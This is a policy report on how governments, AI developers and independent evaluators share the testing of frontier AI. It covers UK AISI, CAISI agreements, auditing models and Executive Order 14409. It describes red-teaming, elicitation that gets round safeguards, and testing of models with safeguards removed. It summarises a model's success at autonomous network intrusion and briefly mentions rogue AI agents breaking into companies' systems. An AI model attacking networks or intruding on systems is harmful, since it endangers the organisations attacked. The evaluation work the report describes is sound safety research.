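# Public-private partnerships and multi-stakeholder networks for evaluating frontier AI

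## What frontier AI evaluation involves and what each party brings to it

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models to establish what they can do, what they tend to do and what a determined user can make them do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and run their own tests. Since 2023, government institutes and independent organisations have also tested the models, often before release, but they need the companies to give them access. The companies have little of the intelligence on weapons and hostile hackers that some tests require, and the public has reason to discount their reassurances about their own products. Public-private partnerships and multi-stakeholder networks are attempts to combine the companies' access with the knowledge and independence of outside testers.

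### Origins

The present arrangements date from 2023, when fifteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House that called for external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The same year, the British government gave a new Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million so that neutral third parties would assess the risks. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, welcomed these moves but warned that badly designed scrutiny could create a false sense of security.

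Several governments have set up national institutes to evaluate frontier AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023, and the United States founded a counterpart the same year. By September 2024 France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had institutes with similar mandates, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024). In 2025 the British body became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up bodies of this kind. UK AISI reports that it has tested more than 30 leading models.

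### Terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The 2023 paper used "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions it proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do, but it conceded that the wording was too loose for a regulation. The 2026 definition is easier to apply because test scores determine which models qualify, but a model stops qualifying once it falls more than a year behind, whatever harm it could still do.

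"Evaluation" broadly means measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. An audit is narrower. The auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and evaluations of the model may supply part of the evidence. Elliot Jones told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that auditors know from the start what they will do and what they are testing against, as accountants do with a company's books, and that they may examine staff and governance as well as the model. Frontier AI has few agreed standards to audit against, so most outside testing is still evaluation. The literature does not keep the two terms separate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024), for instance, counts exploratory evaluations as audits.

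A third-party evaluator tests a model but is neither its developer nor its customer. It may be a government institute, a university group, a nonprofit or a commercial firm. Most work from outside the developer's company, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators with some of the access an employee has.

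The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several evaluation techniques. The cheapest is an automated set of questions, with the answers graded by a second AI model against a marking scheme written by human experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and works through a long task on its own. In red-teaming, a specialist tests how far the model will help with either the steps of a chosen scenario, such as a particular crime, or an open goal, such as making a lot of money. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests cover a wide range of topics quickly but resemble real use poorly. Uplift studies are closer to real use, but they take so long that no institute can run one for every risk.

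How much an evaluator can learn also depends on how much access it has. With black-box access, the evaluator writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour), and lets the evaluator train the model further, which can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) compares black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its source code. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents about the model's training data, methods and the developer's own test results. An evaluator with good documents can aim even black-box tests at likely weak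 points.

### Designing the test, collecting the evidence, judging it

Stein and colleagues divide any examination of this kind into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence with it, and judging the evidence. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, developing the method means choosing or writing questions that match the risk at issue and packaging them as software. Collecting evidence means running the model through the questions, which can take considerable engineering to get the model and the software to work together. To judge the evidence, the examiner reads the results, decides whether further tests or corrections are needed, and writes the report.

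Evaluation design begins with a risk model, an account of how a capability would lead to harm, and the rest of the test should follow from it. If the concern is misuse by beginners, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and the AI Security Institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Designers can't safely test some harms directly, so they substitute a milder task and then have to show that success at it is evidence of how the model would do on the dangerous one. They also need a baseline, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how experts or novices would do on the same task, with how much time, and with or without the internet.

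Collecting the evidence is difficult because a model may fail a test either because it lacks the skill or because the tester prompted it poorly. Drawing out a model's full ability, known as *elicitation*, involves rewording prompts, adding software tools, training the model further and getting round its safeguards. In its early account of this work, UK AISI said it was still a long way from being able to claim that it drew out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could. Testers who refine their approach on the same tasks they later score will instead overstate what the model can do.

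It takes judgement to infer from a score how dangerous a system is. UK AISI said it aimed to set in advance, for each worrying capability, the result that should trigger action. It did not think the science was mature enough for an evaluation to certify that a system was safe. That caution still matters when a developer cites an outside test as reassurance.

In practice, one body often has to do more than one of these jobs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that developing and conducting an evaluation can overlap. Interpreting a result correctly may require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Manual elicitation also takes trial and error on a particular model, so the designer may need as much access to it as the person who runs the final test. A government therefore cannot count on being able to order a finished test from a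 university and run it without help.

### What each party has and lacks

Developers have the model, the usage logs, the training records, the computing power and much of the expertise. Kalkar and colleagues argue that having these resources lets developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Developers also have a stake in the result, because they must judge whether a model is safe enough to release while competing to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In arguing for outside testing, Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, but they think that even an earnest developer would miss important flaws, because people can use a model in so many ways and its inner workings are so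 hard to understand.

Governments have classified information, which companies lack, about weapons and the people who might seek them, and they have staff cleared to use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that for certain catastrophic risks proper assessment "will necessarily include working with government officials". Governments can also legislate, which gives them an authority that no other evaluator has. Thurnherr and colleagues note, however, that much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model explains or troubleshoots laboratory methods without using secret material.

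Governments are short of specialists. Thurnherr and colleagues attribute this partly to caution with public money and partly to bureaucratic slowness in new fields, while private firms attract people with rare technical skills. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that building the institute's test suites took thousands of hours, even though AISI is one of the largest teams of its kind in the world. Stein and colleagues give what they call a rough estimate, by analogy with nuclear safety, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

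Nonprofits and academics contribute methods, a wider range of expertise and some independence from the company. They can also try experimental approaches and repeat one another's work, which improves the science. They mostly lack access, time and money. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) finds that outsiders get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research, a specialist evaluation organisation, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under UK AISI's early scheme, automated tests take a few days, tests with some manual work one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming several weeks. Less than a week therefore leaves time for little beyond automated tests.

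Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. One that depends on repeat business from the companies it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Civil society groups and ordinary users are further removed from the companies and see different things. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives them the task of reporting warning signs and harms from real-world use, some of which no test before release would catch.

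### Partnerships and networks

In this field, a public-private partnership is an agreement between a government and a company, such as CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A multi-stakeholder network connects several kinds of organisation, such as companies, governments, universities and civil society groups, which share tests, data or standards. Two outside organisations that test the same model under separate contracts do not form a network unless they share such things with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, which several large developers founded to work together on safety, is not a multi-stakeholder network by itself because its founders are all companies.

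A partnership can handle confidential material because two parties can agree on exactly who sees the model and what information may be shared outside the partnership. A network is better for material that becomes more useful when widely shared. Inspect, the software framework in which UK AISI writes its tests, is open-source, so a university or a company can use the same tools and compare results. Under both forms, the parties still depend on each other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes governments as reliant on companies' technical capabilities and researchers' knowledge, and companies as reliant on public trust and national policy. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies come to steer the officials who should oversee them. That risk is probably greater in a bilateral partnership, where no third party is present to object.

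### An example: testing for dangerous help with cyberattacks

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows what each party contributes. Anthropic, which announced the model in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, gave the institute early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood recounts in *That Mythos moment*. The institute had tracked the cyber skills of AI systems since 2023, so it could compare the new model with earlier ones.

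Test designers need to know how real attackers work and which missing abilities currently limit them in order to decide what to measure. The most detailed information about this is highly sensitive, and a government body can draw on it where a university usually cannot. UK AISI built its tests itself, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, the model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden marker. These test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains many together, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 linked steps to overcome. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

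On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It took over the simulated network completely in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising when each run reached its limit on computation, so these figures probably understate what the model can do. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

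The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. The simulations had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Anthropic retained the decision about release and offered the model to a limited group of organisations to help them secure their own systems.

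## Dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors

The British government's own staff tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks they had built. In other industries, private inspectors or even the manufacturer often do the testing, while officials write the rules and check the inspectors. Governments have too few AI specialists to run every evaluation themselves, so they have to decide which ones need a public body and which they can leave to others.

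### Nine auditing regimes compared

Stein and colleagues studied nine existing regimes for guidance. Eight are American: airworthiness certification of civil aircraft, approval of medical software, authorisation of radio devices, audits of public companies' accounts, oversight of securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each regime they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then asked which features of an industry are associated with heavy state involvement.

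They scored seven features as high, medium or low. Direct measures, such as the average cost of an audit, were mostly unavailable, so they used public data as proxies.

| Feature | Proxy | What counts as "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm to third parties | Most relevant event in the UK's National Risk Register | Catastrophic impact, as in a nuclear accident |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant international (ISO) standards and the share still in development | Over 2,000 pages, and over half in development |
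| Cost of verifying the company's claims | Invasiveness of the test procedure | Experiments in real conditions of use |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government rules on who may see it | Only people with a legitimate need who pass further security checks |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | Above 1,000 |
| Specialised skill | Market salary for the work | Above $150,000 a year |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | Above 15 million |

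The first four features make up what the study calls criticality. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares, so a market with a few large firms has a high score. For advanced AI, the study assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives a score of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. Their role was largest in nuclear cybersecurity, where an accident could be catastrophic, the information is restricted, and the regulator takes part in all three steps of the audit. Aviation ranked second, because inspectors need experiments on real aircraft and export controls cover much of the technical information. Medical software and online platforms followed, and public bodies were active at every step there too.

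For radio devices, public bodies set the rules and assess the private auditors, who collect and judge the evidence on each device. There are too many kinds of device for officials to test them all, and a faulty one does relatively little harm. Stein and colleagues estimate that about eight full-time public employees run this scheme, compared with about 1,800 doing equivalent work in aviation.

The pattern has exceptions. A cyberattack on the power grid could be catastrophic and the information involved is highly sensitive, yet the regulator mainly develops standards and leaves the other two steps to others. Radio devices also score high on information sensitivity because of export controls, although the study attributes private auditing in that industry partly to less sensitive information. Some proxies also fit poorly. For medical software, the closest event in the risk register was an accident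 with dangerous goods, and the study scored the potential harm as high even though the register lists the impact as "limited".

The authors claim only an association, since nine cases cannot establish a cause. They ranked the regimes without measuring how far apart they were, and they concede that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. More importantly, they never measured whether the audits worked. They assumed, following a theory from institutional economics, that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. The comparison therefore shows how governments have divided the work, but it is weaker evidence about how they should divide it.

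The study also leaves the position of AI open. With low counted as 1 and high as 3, the average across all seven features is 1.5 for securities ratings, 1.86 for power grids and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it proves to be and what the audit covers. Someone who expects modest harm from AI could therefore accept the whole study and still conclude that the state should mostly supervise private auditors.

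### Choosing the auditor for a test

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into a three-step procedure for deciding who should carry out a given audit.

1. **Criticality.** Decide whether the audit is critical enough to need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. A company may choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standard.
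2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them at reasonable cost. A high volume of audits favours private firms, provided that the work doesn't require sensitive information.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers.

The third step involves four types of auditor. Public bodies are the most independent and can demand access, but they expand slowly. Private auditors appointed by a public body have fewer conflicts of interest than those a company hires, but tendering is slow. Auditors chosen by the company can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient if they want repeat business. The company's internal auditors know the product best but share the company's interest in releasing it.

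An auditor needs only black-box access to run a standard benchmark, such as a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The process is mostly automated, and the results reveal little that an attacker could use. Many firms have engineers who can run these benchmarks, and competition among firms might improve the methods. The study therefore assigns benchmarks to a private market under public oversight. It does the same for governance audits and most security audits, because other industries already have established methods for them.

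The first step doesn't perfectly fit even this case. A benchmark has a standard procedure, but the study describes the risks of advanced AI as highly uncertain, so only one of the two conditions for letting a company choose its auditor is met. This is a reason for a public body to review the results even when a private firm runs the test. Questions about dangerous subjects need further care, because a leaked test set could enter a model's training data and make later scores meaningless.

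In a white-box adversarial test, specialists work with a model's internals to get it to help with, say, a biological weapon. The test is critical because the potential harm is severe, the method isn't standardised, the findings could show an attacker how to misuse the model, and the testers need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. At the second step, there is no strong objection to using a public body, because so few companies can afford to train such models that the number of audits stays manageable. The study recommends using a public body or publicly appointed specialists with security clearances, possibly in a joint team with senior staff from the developer.

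The division is less clear in practice because, as Thurnherr and colleagues found, the person who designs a test often needs to experiment on the model itself. If a state hands all routine testing to private firms, its staff may also lose the practice they need for the difficult tests. Stein and colleagues observe that regulators in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medicine first learned through continued access to company information. That experience enabled them to write more standardised guidance, which later allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. By that reasoning, the state should at first do more of the testing itself than it intends to do in the long term.

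### How many staff a public body would need

The earlier estimate of hundreds of staff comes from two calculations. The first extrapolates from staffing at existing regulators. Stein and colleagues estimated how many full-time employees audit each industry, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has 1,822 staff for $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 per billion dollars. At that ratio, AI would need roughly 720 staff, which the study reports as a range of 600 to 900. The same method gives 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 250 to 400 based on power-grid cybersecurity, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. It gives fewer than 30 based on the models with the least direct public auditing, such as those for radio devices and accounting.

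These numbers are less reliable than they look. Agencies seldom publish how many people work on audits, so the study often divided a department's staff equally among its listed tasks. The nuclear figure is based on 36 staff and an estimated US market of $0.36 billion, so a small error in either changes the result by hundreds. Those inputs also give 100 staff for each billion dollars, not the 66.67 the study used. Revenue is a doubtful measure of the demand for audits. If AI companies doubled their sales without training any more models, the method would double its estimate of the auditors needed. The study acknowledges that demand for audits need not track the size of the industry.

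The second calculation is based on the tests themselves. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated the staff needed to audit one advanced model. Within one to three years, if criticality is high, automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Four other kinds of work would each take 10 to 100 people for a month: expert red-teaming, drawing out hidden capabilities, studying how people interact with the model, and assessing its effects on society. Together, these four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals, and the experts attributed the uncertainty mainly to continuing changes in AI and the complexity of the threats. Even at the lower end, auditing several models a year would require a sizeable team.

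Both methods of estimating staff needs give order-of-magnitude figures. A state that wants to test dangerous capabilities directly, as it inspects aircraft, needs a staff in the hundreds. In industries where regulators examine complex products themselves, most of those staff are technical specialists. A few dozen people could supervise private auditors. The study suggests that a public body handle surges in work by keeping a pool of accredited outside experts it can appoint quickly under agreements made in advance.

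### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is one of the study's main examples of close public involvement, but it has also had a notorious failure of delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

Boeing employees had done much of the checking. Under the FAA's delegation programme, some of them served as "authorized representatives", who were supposed to act for the regulator while still employed by Boeing. According to Brundage and colleagues, delegation had grown until Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts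 who objected.

Congress's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX took 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee attributes the insufficient oversight to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation and production pressure among the report's five main factors. The committee also found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, including the existence of the flight-control software at the centre of the investigation.

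Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for caution about its harshest judgements, such as the charge of capture. But one of its most important points relies on what Boeing and the FAA themselves suggested, that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, a compliant process approved an aircraft model that crashed twice in less than five months.

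The case supports the first step of Stein and colleagues' procedure, since aircraft certification is a critical audit and the people doing it weren't independent. It also exposes a weakness in their evidence. They worked out who audits what mainly from agency websites and federal laws, which set out formal duties. By that measure the FAA is deeply involved in aviation safety, but a regulator with a duty to judge evidence can still sign off what the company's employees have decided. Stein and colleagues also use the FAA's workforce as a benchmark for their staffing estimates without showing that it was large enough to do the job.

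The closest AI parallel to the 737 MAX case is a government institute that accepts a developer's own test results and adds its name to them. The case is weaker evidence against private auditors who are independent of the company, because Boeing's representatives lacked that independence. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that auditors must be independent third parties. But they argue that government agencies struggle to pay enough to keep specialists, and that an agency without expertise becomes a "rubber stamp". They therefore favour private auditors under public oversight, which they think would also make politically motivated investigations less likely. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing.

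Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections, but still allowed some delegation.

### Licensed private governance bodies

A more radical alternative would give private organisations much of the regulator's job as well as the testing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to annual audits in return for protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover a developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence,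 and a private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules.

Ball first questions the state's capacity to oversee AI. Effective oversight will probably require using AI, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Legislatures also underfund the agencies they create. His example is the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which has lacked the money to properly enforce export controls on AI chips, even though the controls have often had bipartisan support. The bureau also works with outdated computer systems. He argues that philanthropists and other private funders could pay for private bodies more reliably.

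Oversight also needs to adapt quickly, because developers update their models often and new training methods already fall outside legal definitions based on the computing power used in training. Competing private bodies could try different standards and drop those that fail, whereas a single regulator would impose one approach on everyone. Ball also worries that AI companies and professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, would lobby a central regulator.

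His argument about recruitment is more cautious. He notes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI institutes have hired able people despite government pay scales, so he doesn't count hiring among the problems unique to the state. This weakens a common argument for private auditors, which Brundage and colleagues also make, but it doesn't affect his points about funding and technology.

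One objection is that private bodies would compete on leniency. Developers could switch between them, so a body that gave a large client a failing result might lose that client. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers could also leave a strict body and have no oversight at all. These bodies would be auditors chosen by the company, which Stein and colleagues consider suitable only for well-understood risks and standard tests.

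Ball anticipates this and relies on collective punishment. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose its legal protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because it could lose its protection through another company's carelessness. The commission would also audit and relicense each body periodically. To keep the bodies independent of industry, Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

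The threat of revocation might work against a small body with few clients. But if most leading developers had gathered under one body, revocation would expose them all at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that over one company's failure. Ball calls the instrument blunt and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. In his example, the commission uses it after a major harm, which is late for a catastrophic risk, even if the threat improves incentives beforehand. Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Ball, propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that inspects financial auditors. It would hold individual auditors to standards subject to final government approval and could withdraw their accreditation, so it could act against poor work before an accident.

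The two positions overlap on the most sensitive tests. Ball thinks it worthwhile to give models to the government before release so that it can test for national security risks, which is the work that Stein and colleagues most want a public body to do. They disagree about who should set and enforce standards for the rest, but Ball's doubts about state capacity also apply to his own scheme. His commission must judge whether a private body is technically competent and whether it has overlooked a developer's failures. To do that before something goes wrong, the commission would need many of the specialists and much of the funding that he doubts the state will provide.

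## Government testing agreements with AI developers

Stein and colleagues agree with Ball that the government itself should test for the gravest national security risks. The American and British governments already do so, but no national law in either country requires developers to hand over unreleased models. Officials obtain models by agreement, so the developer must consent to what they test and for how long.

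### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

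On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the agreements cover every major American frontier developer, although Meta was not among the five companies.

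By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. Testing had become routine, but it is unclear how many models CAISI examined in time to influence a release, because the agreements cover testing both before and after release and NIST did not break down the total or name the models.

Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted its web page about the three new agreements, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deletion doesn't seem to have ended the agreements, since two sources familiar with CAISI's work told the AI news publication Transformer that the testing continued (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The text of the announcement also remained public because NIST had sent it out as an email bulletin.

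### How a test by agreement works

First, the developer gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. An ordinary version would refuse many dangerous requests, and testers could not easily tell whether it was unable to answer or only trained to refuse. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could obtain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. This differs from white-box access because testers can query such a version without seeing its internal workings.

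CAISI's staff then test the model, and evaluators from other parts of the government may join them. Other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. These arrangements give CAISI, a small technical office, access to specialists in fields such as weapons and intelligence, whom it could not employ itself.

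The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where testers can write questions that draw on secret information and compare the model's answers with what the government knows. The developer may be unable to see everything behind a result, since only its staff with security clearances could read the classified parts.

After the test, CAISI shares information with the developer, which can use it to improve the product. NIST calls these improvements voluntary, so a developer can receive a worrying result and release the model unchanged. According to Transformer, no government agency has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings either.

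The public learns little directly from this process. The main source is often the developer's system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests that usually accompanies its release. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, reported something the developer left out, or produced results too sensitive to publish.

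Without an agreement, a public body has much less access to developers' models. In November 2026 New York launched a state testing programme with more than 80 scientists and access to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that these researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. They may find flaws in a model after its release, but they cannot warn anyone beforehand.

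### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route for testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main role to three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The framework would work roughly as follows:

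1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a set threshold.
2. Officials assess the model using the classified benchmark.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

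The developer still decides when to release the model to the public. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). A full 30 days would be far longer than the few days outside testers have recently had with some models, and would allow time for expert red-teaming.

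The order leaves the first two steps vague. Officials need to run a model to score it, so a developer presumably has to provide some access before the 30 days begin. Further training may also make the model more capable, so a score just below the threshold could be out of date by release.

The framework is also narrower than CAISI's agreements. Its benchmark measures only hacking ability, while CAISI also evaluates risks from biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order gives CAISI no lead role, but it instructs the three bodies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. According to BGR, the earlier draft did not include this consultation requirement.

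The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could become targets for attackers. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to do the work within their existing budgets.

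### The NSA director's two roles

Critics have also objected to the power the order gives one official. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

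The order's wording is less clear than this criticism implies. It requires the three bodies to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) gives another reading, in which the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

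The criticism is still largely right. Under any of these readings, the NSA helps write the standard, and if its director also designates models, the agency is applying a test it helped design. The officials the director must consult all work for the same administration, so their advice may correct some errors but isn't an outside check.

Combining the roles has a precedent in nuclear cybersecurity, but it is harder to defend here because the benchmark is secret and outside researchers cannot check it for flaws. There is good reason to keep the questions secret, since a leak would spoil the test and show attackers what the government considers dangerous. There is less reason to keep secret the rules on who decides, how long a review lasts and how a developer can challenge a result.

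### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The testing metrics were also secret, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems.

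The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists still described the assessment of models and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes. The framework appears to have remained unpublished in early December. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing an October report by the news site The Information, says that CAISI has a role in the framework but doesn't describe that role.

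As a result, outsiders cannot tell which developers have joined, how much access they give or whether the government has designated any model as covered. A developer could say it takes part in government testing, and outsiders would not know whether that meant a month of work or a brief demonstration.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests, because the government has other ways to stop a model. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that the findings had little influence on a decision driven by competing advisers to the president. Developers may therefore cooperate hoping to avoid such action, but they may also worry that the results of a test they agreed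 to will be used as evidence for it.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

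In a letter dated 26 June and published by his office, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing documents about the testing agreements. Both men were responding to press reports, so their letters do not independently confirm that officials gave the instruction.

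The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found on 8 November, three months after the deadline for the framework, that CAISI was no longer releasing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. The claim that the publications stopped is therefore well supported, but the account of who ordered the halt, and why, still depends mainly on the Journal's unnamed sources.

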